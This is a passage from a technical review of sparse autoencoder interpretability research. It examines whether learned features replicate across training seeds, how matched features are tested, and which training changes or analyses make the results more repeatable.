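| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Fails |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Fails |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.38 | Fails |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.20 | Passes |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Just passes |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | Fails |

In the first row, the two features fire on exactly the same tokens with exactly the same strength, but a decoder cosine at the usual threshold of 0.7 isn't enough for the pair to pass. With $r = 1$, a pair passes only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. Changing the strength of the match barely helps, since even the best value, $r = c\rho$, gives an error of $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which can't fall below 0.51 when the decoder cosine is 0.7. A pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87 to pass, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees,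 compared with 46 degrees at the usual threshold.

The layer error is a good predictor of the output test. Li compared it with a cosine rule, which predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. All the thresholds came from the SAEs used to design the test. These are the numbers of wrong predictions for 2,560 pairs on new images:

| Prediction based on | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
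|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common result | 316 | 1,045 | 777 |
| Decoder and encoder cosines | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Layer error | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| $\rho$ alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| $r$ alone | 1,102 | 594 | 328 |

Li thought of the layer error after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on a second sample of features. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the first sample.

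The cosine rule works well enough that directions are still useful. On the original test images, between 98% and 99.9% of the pairs it accepted passed the output test. Most of its mistakes were rejections of pairs that passed. Li had planned to show that the output test gives clearly better information than the cosine rule, but the difference met the required margin in only one setting, by a single pair out of 2,560, and in none on new images. A study that has only the weights of two SAEs could make its matches much more reliable evidence of a shared effect by raising the threshold well above 0.7.

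Neither rule fully replaces the output test, because later layers can amplify or reduce a small difference. One pair in the third setting had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45 on images not used to select it. Such mistakes are rare, and the layer test added only 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. Li suggests using the layer error to screen pairs and keeping the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

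### Matching by firing context in language models

Cao and colleagues match features across layers by comparing the contexts in which they fire, without using decoder directions, and the same method could also match features from two seeds. For each feature, they take the tokens on which it fires most strongly and weight each one in proportion to the feature's activation, with the weights summing to 1. They represent every token by the model's activation vector at the target layer, which puts the contexts of both features in the same space.

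The distance between two features is the least work needed to turn one set of weighted contexts into the other. If $w_p$ and $w'_q$ are the weights and $C_{pq}$ is the cost of moving weight from context $p$ to context $q$, then

$$D = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,C_{pq}, \qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_p, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq} = w'_q$$

where $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount moved. This is an optimal transport problem, and $D$ is called the Wasserstein distance. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't change $D$.

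In terms of the layer error, this method measures something close to $\rho$ on the strongest activations and ignores $c$ and $r$. Two features that fire on the same tokens would count as a perfect match even if they added opposite directions. Encouragingly, $\rho$ alone predicted the output test nearly as well as the full layer error in Li's experiments. But Li had already paired the features by decoder direction, so $\rho$ might be less reliable on its own.

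Cao and colleagues tested their matches by substitution. They replaced features in the target layer's SAE with their matches from the other layer, and measured the language model's cross-entropy loss and how much of the activations' variance the altered SAE explained. They also had a language model caption each feature and judge whether the matched captions were similar. These are the results for adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B:

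| Matching method | Judged similar | Cross-entropy loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing contexts | 58.6% | 2.74784 | 0.7196 |
| Decoder cosine | 20.4% | 2.74774 | 0.7181 |
| Decoder distance | 17.2% | 2.74781 | 0.7188 |
| Attribution patching | 27.2% | 2.74804 | 0.7105 |

Attribution patching selects the feature with the highest estimated importance for the target feature. The judged similarity of the matches varies by a factor of more than three, but the loss changes by only 0.0003. Either the judge is wrong about most of the matches or the substitution test is not sensitive enough to detect bad ones. The second explanation seems more likely, because a single feature contributes very little to the loss or to the total variance. Li avoids this problem by dividing each pair's error by the size of the first feature's effect.

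The judged similarity has a different weakness. The captions describe the tokens on which a feature fires, and the highest-scoring method also matches features by those tokens. Cao and colleagues provide better evidence with a small experiment on addition. They recorded how features in one layer of Gemma responded to all 100 sums of two single digits. A feature for "the first number is 5", for example, fires in only one row of the resulting grid. Volunteers compared these grids without knowing which method had produced each match, and ranked the firing-context matches well above the others. This is good evidence that the matched features detect the same thing, but it doesn't show that removing them has the same effect.

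*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that independently trained transformers, the largest being Pythia 70M, compute the same function with residual streams that differ by an apparently random rotation. One rotation, fitted on a single batch of activations, was enough to transfer SAE dictionaries and steering vectors from one network to another without retraining. Features from two such networks may therefore have a low cosine similarity only because the networks' coordinates have not been aligned.

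It is unclear how many matched features from two SAEs on the same language model would pass Li's test. Results from vision encoders may not carry over to language models. Li also removed only one feature at a time, so the errors may not stay small when a researcher edits dozens at once. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted whole groups of features from GPT-2 SAEs, but this measured how much each group matters, not whether its matches do the same job. An easy first check would be to calculate the layer error for the matched features in Paulo and Belrose's public Pythia SAEs.

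## Can training be changed so that results repeat?

Researchers have tried to make features repeat by restricting their directions, changing the loss, computing better codes and combining several runs. Most of these changes raise agreement between seeds, but they also lower reconstruction accuracy, require more compute or leave fewer usable features. In one prominent case, most of the agreement came from giving every run the same starting point.

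### Building features from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed building every decoder direction out of the training data. K-means clustering first summarises the activations by a set of cluster centres, or centroids $c_j$. Each decoder direction then has to be a weighted average of these centroids:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

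Archetypal SAEs tie features to the data, which should make runs differ less, and they were more similar across seeds than ordinary SAEs. A relaxed version also lets each direction move a limited distance from its average.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation. K-means gives the same centroids whenever its data and its own seed are the same, and each feature starts at one centroid. Two runs therefore begin with identical decoders, even if their encoders differ. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs that started at the centroids but were free to move anywhere. Agreement here is the mean cosine after one-to-one matching:

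| SAE | DINOv2: agreement | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia 160M: agreement | Pythia 160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| TopK, started at the centroids | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The SAEs without the constraint agreed more and reconstructed better, so the constraint did not cause the agreement. In another test, Brzozowski and Chung initialized the weights $w_{ij}$ of archetypal SAEs randomly, which left the runs with the same centroids but different starting features. After 50 million tokens on Pythia, the average cosine to the nearest feature in the other run was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint slowed the runs' convergence.

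Cosine similarity can also overstate the agreement of archetypal SAEs, because activations often have a large average vector that every centroid contains. In Pythia, pairs of centroids had a mean cosine of 0.36 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation, and almost exactly 0 afterwards. The original paper describes standardising the activations, which would fix this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. They subtract the average in their own tests, so this problem does not affect the results in the table.

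These tests cover only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not tune the settings. But two other groups also had trouble with archetypal SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text, and *Beyond SAEs* left the method out of its comparison because training was not stable enough.

Starting every run at the same centroids is an easy way to get similar dictionaries. But we learn little from that similarity about whether the data would have led the runs to the same features from different starting points.

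### Putting the features in order

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) impose a strict order on the features. Their ordered SAEs extend Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activations. Matryoshka training samples some of these parts, while an ordered SAE uses every position in the dictionary.

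Imposing an order on the features can narrow the choice between solutions that reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose two features reconstruct vectors in a plane and can have negative activations. Almost any two directions in the plane do this equally well. If the first feature must also reconstruct the vectors as well as possible on its own, it has to point in the direction in which they vary most, which rules out nearly all the alternatives.

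Wang and colleagues prove only that ordering fixes the order of features in settings where the solution is otherwise unique. Matching already handles differences in order, so the theorem does not imply that more features will recur. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, they report that ordering can improve agreement over Matryoshka SAEs, but these are a weak baseline for agreement. On the image model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* found a mean matched cosine of only 0.27 for Matryoshka SAEs, compared with 0.56 for TopK.

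### Penalising weights and reweighting errors

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the squared size of the SAE's weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|_2^2 + \|W_{dec}\|_2^2\right)$$

In the language-model experiments, the decoder columns have a fixed length of one, so only the encoder part of the penalty has an effect. On Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that were strict matches from under 2% to about 35%.

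Most of the dictionary's features died in the process, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 at $k = 40$. About 35% of the remaining features is roughly 600 matching features, while 2% of the original dictionary is about 330. The matching share therefore rose by a factor of at least 17, but the number of matching features may not have doubled. Part of the gain may also come from a weak baseline, since other TopK SAEs on the same layer agreed far more without any penalty.

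According to the paper, much of the benefit probably comes from the smaller final dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, and would take less compute than training one with 16,384 features and losing 90% of them.

It is unclear whether the penalty also makes features more useful for steering. A language model judged that steering worked in 13.0% of attempts with penalised features, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. But the 13.0% covers only the 185 of 300 penalised features that had a valid written explanation, whereas all 300 unpenalised features had one. If we count the missing attempts as failures, the rate for penalised features falls to 8.0%, which is not clearly different from 6.3%.

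Gerasimov and colleagues changed how the loss weighs errors. Ordinary squared error puts little weight on directions in which activations hardly vary, so it may barely constrain features there. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, their loss is

$$r^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary squared error, and raising $\alpha$ gives more weight to the low-variance directions. The new loss also reduced the share of unstable features, but explained variance fell substantially. Some drop is unavoidable, because explained variance depends on ordinary squared error, which training no longer minimises.

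### Removing the obstacles to a unique answer

Nelson and colleagues identified three properties of ordinary SAEs that prevent a unique solution, and fixed them one at a time. The first change, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both directions along an axis.

The second change is a penalty on similar features that fire together. For each input, it takes the set $S$ of the $2k$ features with the largest activations before selection. With directions of length one, the penalty equals

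$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \ne j}} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

up to sampling noise. The third change replaces the one-step encoder with five steps, each of which uses the previous code to compute a better one.

These are the results for SAEs with 4,096 features and $k = 40$. "Same active features" is the overlap between the sets of matched features that fire on the same input in two runs:

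| Version | Pythia 160M: error | Pythia: agreement | Pythia: same active features | DINOv2: agreement | DINOv2: same active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With five encoder steps as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The simplest change gave the best dictionary agreement on both models but increased reconstruction error by 7% to 8%. The more elaborate versions produced less agreement, although the full version was almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data.

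The penalty worked as intended on Pythia, lowering the average in the formula from 0.183 to 0.114. The expected value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions is $79/768$, or about 0.103, so there was little left to reduce. Yet the dictionaries did not become more alike. Similar features that fire together are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining disagreement at this width.

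Negative activations may also make single features harder to use. In *Beyond SAEs*, the version with AbsTopK and the similarity penalty scored 0.24 at identifying image classes from one CLIP feature, while TopK scored 0.46. The gap was smaller with five features (0.50 and 0.53), and language models showed no such drop. One feature may have to represent different concepts with its positive and negative values, which would make it a poor detector for either.

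### Solving for the code of every input

*Beyond SAEs* introduces Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which has no encoder. For every input, it searches for the code that best balances accuracy and sparsity:

$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec}z - b\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The search takes 30 steps of the standard FISTA algorithm. Each step adjusts the code to reduce the error, shrinks the activations slightly and sets negative ones to zero. The L1 penalty leaves the nonzero activations too small, so five more steps refit them without the penalty. The decoder then takes one training step while the code stays fixed. An extra penalty pushes features apart if they fire on the same input and point in similar directions.

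On artificial data with 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE found the directions almost perfectly, with a mean cosine of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Searching for better activations with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 true directions, the SAE's dictionary was poor, and better activations barely helped. ConSDL therefore uses the search throughout training, so that the dictionary is learned from good activations. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

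ConSDL's gains are smaller on real activations. Across two vision models and two language models, its matched features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.84 and a mean activation correlation of 0.78, while six other types of SAE averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. Compared with the best other type on each measure, ConSDL improved the cosine by only 1.9% and the correlation by 13.3%, so it makes more difference to when features activate than to their directions.

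Adding the parts of the method separately gives an unexpected result. These are the scores for dictionaries of 12,288 features with about 128 active at a time:

| Version | CLIP: agreement | CLIP: duplicates | Pythia 160M: agreement | Pythia: duplicates | Pythia: dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code search only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
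| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 |
| Full ConSDL | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On both models, the version with the highest agreement has thousands of near-copies of its own features. If two runs both contain many copies of the same easily found directions, one-to-one matching can pair the copies across runs, which raises the average agreement. Agreement for this version fell when *Beyond SAEs* removed the duplicates. The full method has lower agreement but is clearly the better dictionary, so anyone claiming improved agreement should also report the number of duplicates.

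The code search is slow. On an Nvidia H100 chip, training at this width took 10.5 microseconds per Pythia token, compared with 1.05 for TopK. For the 500 million tokens in the experiment, that is about 87 minutes instead of 9, not counting the time to produce the activations. Using the finished dictionary took about 22 times as long as with TopK. All methods trained on the same number of tokens, so a TopK SAE could have trained on about ten times as many with the same compute. Some of ConSDL's advantage might disappear in that comparison, since longer training also makes ordinary SAEs agree more. *Beyond SAEs* did not test models with billions of parameters.

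Better codes improved agreement here, but Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder reduced it on real activations. ConSDL's L1 penalty may explain the difference, because it can favor one dictionary over others that are equally accurate. AbsTopK has nothing comparable. Running ConSDL with a fixed number of active features and no L1 penalty would test this.

### Pooling features from several runs

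Another approach is to train several ordinary SAEs and combine their features into a new one. Gerasimov and colleagues go through the features of the finished runs and add each one to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature recurs across the runs, keep the 16,384 that recur most often, and train the new SAE on about 2 million tokens.

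The new SAE reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one and scored slightly higher on automated interpretability (0.850 versus 0.818) and on sparse probing with one feature (0.673 versus 0.656). It did slightly worse on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, but Chanin checked both tests and found them unreliable. An SAE built from the features that recur least often did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

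The main drawback of pooling is the compute it requires, because every source SAE needs its own full training run. A modest number of runs was enough to remove most unstable features, but ten runs still take ten times as much compute as one. Pooling also discards real features that only one run found, such as the feature for Supreme Court citations in Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

During the brief final training, some of the selected features became less likely to recur. The reconstruction loss seems to push the dictionary back towards features that vary between runs, so longer training might undo more of the gain. High recurrence is also partly guaranteed because the method selects for it. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

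*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes a method by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) that instead selects features over repeated rounds of training. After each round, they keep the features that contribute most to the model's next-token predictions. Only 197 of about 65,000 features persisted through the rounds. A very small core of features may therefore be repeatable, but it would be far from a full list of what the model represents.

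### Does splitting the weights repeat better?

Parameter decomposition might avoid the problem by splitting the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their 67-million-parameter language model, using the MMCS. For the weight pieces, they also measured agreement before training. The last two columns are calculated from their figures:

| What they compared | MMCS | Before training | Ratio | Rescaled |
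|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pieces, output vectors $U$ | 0.481 | 0.126 | 3.8 | 0.41 |
| Weight pieces, input vectors $V$ | 0.516 | 0.130 | 4.0 | 0.44 |
| Weight pieces, whole rank-one matrices | 0.283 | 0.012 | 23 | 0.27 |
| Weight pieces after clustering | 0.318 | not reported | – | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.439 | not reported | – | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.347 | not reported | – | – |
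| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.806 | not reported | – | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.608 | not reported | – | – |

"End to end" means training preserves the network's final output, and "layer by layer" means it reproduces each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe comparing two decompositions trained with different seeds. They don't give the number of seeds or any error bars, so each score may come from a single pair of runs.

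Whether the rank-one matrices or the $U$ vectors look more repeatable depends on how we adjust for chance. The matrices look far more repeatable when we divide by chance, scoring 23 times chance against 3.8 times for the $U$ vectors. If we instead rescale the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the matrices score lower, at 0.27 against 0.41.

This happens because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of two vector cosines:

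$$\cos\left(U_aV_a^\top,\; U_bV_b^\top\right) = \cos(U_a, U_b)\times\cos(V_a, V_b)$$

Multiplying two small chance values gives a tiny baseline, which inflates the ratio. Multiplying two moderate cosines gives a score lower than either, which makes the rescaled score look poor. For example, a pair with both vector cosines at the usual threshold of 0.7 would score only 0.49. The product of the two average vector scores is $0.481 \times 0.516$, or 0.25, not far from the 0.28 for whole matrices. All three scores therefore reflect roughly the same level of agreement, and we can't conclude from the ratio or the rescaled score that one part of a piece repeats better than another.

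The scores for $U$ and $V$ may be too low because of sign differences. Reversing both vectors leaves a piece unchanged, so another run can produce the same piece with both vectors reversed. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an ordinary cosine and do not mention taking absolute values. Without absolute values, a decomposition that repeated perfectly except for random signs would have a $U$ score of about 0.56, because half of the vectors would score 1 and the rest would score at chance level. The rank-one score avoids this problem because it multiplies the two cosines, and the product of two negative cosines is positive.

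The weight pieces repeat about as well as transcoders that also train on the final output, or slightly better. But the transcoders have no chance baseline, and they trained on about 26 times fewer tokens. A fair comparison would also have to score both vectors of each part, which for a transcoder means multiplying the encoder and decoder cosines. So there is no clear evidence that splitting weights gives more repeatable results than splitting activations.

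The training objective makes a much larger difference. Per-layer transcoders score 0.81 when trained layer by layer and 0.44 when trained end to end, a gap almost nine times as large as the one between the end-to-end transcoders and the $U$ vectors. Among Braun and colleagues' SAEs, those trained only on the final output also differed most between seeds. Reproducing a whole layer probably leaves fewer equally good solutions, because it fixes many more numbers than preserving the final output does. But it also makes the method describe activity that may not affect the output, so the more repeatable objective is not necessarily better.

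### Why agreement alone is too easy a target

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most, makes no random choices. Rerunning it on the same data gives the same directions apart from their signs, so it is more repeatable than any SAE. But suppose a network represents two concepts by directions at 0 and 60 degrees, and that they occur equally often, with equal strength and never together. PCA returns axes at 30 and 120 degrees every time, neither of which is a concept's direction. The first axis has a cosine of 0.87 with both concepts, so it would count as a match for either at a threshold of 0.7. PCA also finds at most 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so it cannot separate more concepts than there are dimensions.

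Shared initial weights make agreement even easier to get. If every run froze its decoder at the same random starting weights, the decoders would agree perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with frozen random decoders can still score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Perfect agreement and good test scores together would therefore not show that a dictionary has found the right features.

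Training can also target agreement directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes a method from Marks and colleagues (2024) that trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence that the features are right, because the training produced it. Comparing the group with a second one trained separately would be more informative.

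Agreement between runs is better evidence that a decomposition is correct when the runs start from different initializations and nothing in the training pushes them together. In the artificial data from *Beyond SAEs*, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true directions (0.90), and agreement between activations correlated with recovery of the true activations (0.99). However, this data consisted only of sparse sums of fixed directions. If a real network represents some concepts differently, all the runs could agree on a wrong description.

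We can directly check whether the parts are right only in a network whose parts we already know. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their earlier version of parameter decomposition on such toy models, and it recovered the known mechanisms. We don't know the mechanisms of a language model in advance, so there we have to judge the parts by whether they correctly predict what happens when researchers change the network.

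## Must a decomposition replicate to be useful?

A steering vector that reliably changes a model's output is useful even if it doesn't appear in any other run, but a claim that a model has no feature for deception is much weaker if such a feature might turn up in another run. Researchers who disagree about replication often have different uses in mind, but they also disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts.

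### Why researchers disagree

Song and colleagues want papers to report agreement between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their strongest reason is that research can only accumulate if people study the same objects. When one group publishes an SAE with explanations of its features, other groups build on those explanations, but anything peculiar to that run may not carry over to the next. They add that reconstruction scores can hide how much a type of SAE depends on its seed. Steering, ablation and unlearning also assume that the target feature is well defined, and if it isn't, their results may be specific to one seed.

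For a one-off applied project, however, they accept that longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of compute than a second run, as long as the paper lists the missing replication check as a limitation. They also warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still produce explanations that are plausible but wrong about the model.

Paulo and Belrose expect less from SAEs because of their own low agreement scores. Each run found features that the others lacked, so no single run could provide the list of features the model truly uses. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space. Two runs can then divide it differently without either being wrong.

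The difficulty with this view is that someone has to show that the division is useful, and SAEs compete with other methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that supervised methods often beat SAEs at detecting and steering concepts that researchers can label in advance. The survey describes SAEs as the better choice for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what to look for. But that is also when it matters most what a run has missed.

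Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. Neural networks are highly degenerate, meaning that many different settings of the weights work equally well, and they think a network may similarly have many decompositions that are all faithful to its mechanisms. If so, a method could return a different decomposition on every run and be right each time. They still consider agreement across seeds desirable, other things being equal, but think faithfulness is probably closer to what we want.

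This position suits their results, since their parameter decomposition agreed less across seeds than ordinary transcoders did. It could still be right, but the argument for it has a gap. Even if many different networks can solve the same task, one particular network might have only one good decomposition. To support the claim, we would need two runs that share few pieces and do equally well on a demanding test of faithfulness. If both do badly, they may disagree only because neither is right. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition did much worse when the search for harmful deletions ran longer, so it is too early to assume that its runs are equally faithful.

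One of their measurements makes the idea more plausible. The decomposition's error on the network's hidden activations was 0.41, not far above the 0.33 they got by minimising that error directly. Their objective doesn't require the decomposition to reproduce these activations, but that seems less likely to explain why different runs settle on different pieces, because the decomposition already reproduced them almost as well as it could and agreement was still low.

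Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the reproducible object may sometimes be a subspace, because the features that rarely recur crowd into a region that does. An edit to a whole subspace doesn't depend on which directions a run chose inside it. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. Deleting the subspace from an activation $x$ leaves $x - QQ^\top x$. If another run has rotated the directions by $R$, the edit uses

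$$(QR)(QR)^\top = QRR^\top Q^\top = QQ^\top$$

and the result is identical. This works well for a plane or a handful of dimensions. The unstable features in GPT-2, however, spread over several hundred of its 768 dimensions, and deleting a subspace of that size would destroy most of the activation. A subspace also has no name. Someone who wants to know what the model represents still has to choose directions within it.

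These positions are largely compatible. Barez and colleagues list stability as one of five things to evaluate, along with completeness, causal validity, how accurately a method attributes behaviour to components, and whether people can use the explanations. They recommend describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, but still reporting their stability across seeds.

### Do conclusions survive when features do not?

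A study might reach the same conclusion from every run even if the directions are partly arbitrary. Repeating the whole analysis with each SAE would show how much the conclusion varies.

*PhysSAE* seems to offer a clear case, since it reports stable causal localisation even though its SAEs agreed poorly. Their mean matched cosine was 0.35, barely above the 0.27 or so that random directions could reach with 512 features in 128 dimensions, and only about 8 of the 512 features had a match above 0.7. To measure localisation, *PhysSAE* removes one feature's contribution from the network's last hidden layer and finds the smallest share of the space-time grid that contains 80% of the resulting change in output. This share averaged 17% to 48% for SAE features, depending on the equation, and 41% to 75% for principal components.

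But *PhysSAE* claims stability across seeds of the physics network, and it ran the causal tests on only one of the three SAEs for each network. The claim is also hard to verify, because the paper gives a standard deviation below 0.05 across network seeds for four of the six equations, while the table it cites shows 0.11 to 0.33 for all six. The table's figures seem to include variation between physical concepts, so the variation between seeds could be smaller, but the paper does not report it separately.

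There is a deeper problem with the measure. The change in output at each point of the grid is

$$\Delta u = \alpha\, z_k\,(W_{out}\, d_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation at that point, $d_k$ is its decoder direction, $W_{out}$ holds the network's output weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. For any one feature, everything except $z_k$ is the same across the grid. So the size of the change is proportional to the activation, and "causal localisation" depends only on where the feature fires.

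The sparsity penalty makes features fire in few places whatever the network has learned. On average, a feature in these SAEs fired on roughly 15% to 28% of the grid, so its effect was confined to that area, whereas a principal component is usually nonzero almost everywhere. The control results in *PhysSAE* are consistent with this. A sparse linear dictionary gave more concentrated effects than the SAE on three of the six equations. The paper also compared the features that best tracked a physical quantity with control features of similar strength. By its own definition of the measure, the controls were more concentrated on four equations, although its discussion presents the same numbers as an advantage for the tracked features.

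The conclusion might therefore hold for every SAE seed simply because sparse features are localised. Checking this would be easy because the other two SAEs for each network already exist, but we would learn more about SAEs than about physics networks from a positive result.

One way around this is to compare several networks with the same method, because a bias of the method should affect them all. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on activations from five vision models, using the same images for each model. In every configuration they tried, SAEs trained on one model, a Masked Autoencoder, showed no spatial structure beyond chance, while those trained on the other four showed strong structure. The choice of vision model explained over 90% of the variance on three of their seven measures. The SAE's settings mattered more than the choice of model only for reconstruction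 error.

Gohil and colleagues changed the SAE's settings but did not report a comparison of seeds. Their finding about spatial structure would probably hold with a new seed too, because different settings usually change a dictionary at least as much as a new seed does. The finding also describes whole dictionaries and doesn't depend on any particular feature being present.

In medicine, researchers often want both kinds of conclusion. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained TopK SAEs on a small model of patient records. Only 21% of features recurred across three seeds at a cosine similarity of 0.7. One feature fired on high troponin (a sign of heart damage) together with a high white blood cell count, and was the best single predictor of death in their analysis. They still advise readers to treat individual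 features as illustrations.

Sainsbury and colleagues' broader finding was that SAE features predicted death better than the model's raw activations did, while raw activations were better at predicting length of stay. They write that this appeared stable across the runs they examined, although different features drove the result in different runs. On one dataset, the advantage in predicting death was only 0.022 in AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not measure how much AUC varies between seeds, so we can't tell whether an advantage that small would hold with other seeds.

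More seeds would not have revealed why the advantage disappeared. The full records included events near the end of a hospital stay, such as orders for comfort care, that give away the outcome. With only the first 48 hours of records from the same dataset, SAE features scored 0.836, raw activations 0.914, and a simple count of the entries in the record 0.864. Every run on the full records would have included the same leaked information, so all the runs could have agreed on the misleading result.

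*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* separates two places where seeds matter. It first trains a dictionary of 1,280 clinical concepts, then freezes it and trains a selector to choose the ones behind each patient's prediction. These are the results of retraining different parts:

| What was retrained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Dictionary and selector | Mean decoder cosine 0.724; 77% overlap in clinical variables |
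| Dictionary only | Mean decoder cosine 0.735; 82% overlap in clinical variables |
| Selector only, with the same dictionary | Overlap of top 64 choices 0.708; rank correlation 0.87 |

An overlap of 0.708 (shared choices divided by all choices made by either run) means that two selectors shared about 53 of their top 64 choices. Two random sets of 64 would share about three at most. The selector is therefore fairly repeatable, but about 11 of the 64 choices changed even though the dictionary stayed the same, and a study that retrained only the dictionary would not detect this variation.

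The figures for retraining both parts cover only the dictionary. A doctor would care more about whether two complete runs give the same reasons for the same patient's prediction, since the method is meant to provide those reasons. This agreement is harder to score because the two dictionaries have to be matched before anyone can compare the choices.

### What has to recur for each kind of claim

How much replication a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond the run that produced it:

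| Claim | What has to recur | What one run can show |
|---|---|---|
| This direction detects or steers a concept | Its performance on new inputs | The whole claim |
| This feature is one of the model's own units | A feature with the same firing pattern and effect | That one direction tracks the concept |
| The model computes its answer by this circuit | The same steps, perhaps with different features | That the circuit works in this dictionary |
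| One type of SAE is better than another | The difference in scores, over several seeds of each | Very little |
| The model has no feature for a concept | The failure to find it, with a search that finds similar concepts | Almost nothing |

Replication matters least for probes and steering vectors. If a direction from one SAE detects toxic text accurately on new data, it is a good detector even if the next run finds a different direction that works equally well. The user needs a fair test on data similar to what they will use the detector on. Saying that a certain type of SAE produces good steering vectors is a broader claim, because it predicts the results of future runs. As Barez and colleagues point out, we can't confidently credit an architecture with an improvement that is smaller than the variation between seeds.

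A named feature can support either a small claim or a large one. Barez and colleagues recommend three tests of whether a feature does what its name suggests. Necessity is the share of performance on a behaviour that the model loses without the feature. Sufficiency is the share that remains when only the feature is active. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on others:

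$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(B')|}$$

Here $s(B)$ is the average effect on the target behaviour $B$, and the sum includes the target and a set of control behaviours. If deleting a feature lowers performance by 0.6 on the target and by 0.1 on each of two controls, its specificity is 0.75. Adding four more controls, each with an effect of 0.1, lowers it to 0.5, so specificity scores are comparable only if they use the same controls.

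A feature that passes all three tests has a real effect, but it may not be a basic unit of the model. If one run has a feature for cities and another has separate features for Paris and Tokyo, all three features could pass when tested on suitable behaviours. This would be good evidence that the model distinguishes cities from other things and Paris from Tokyo, but it would give us no reason to call either level the basic one.

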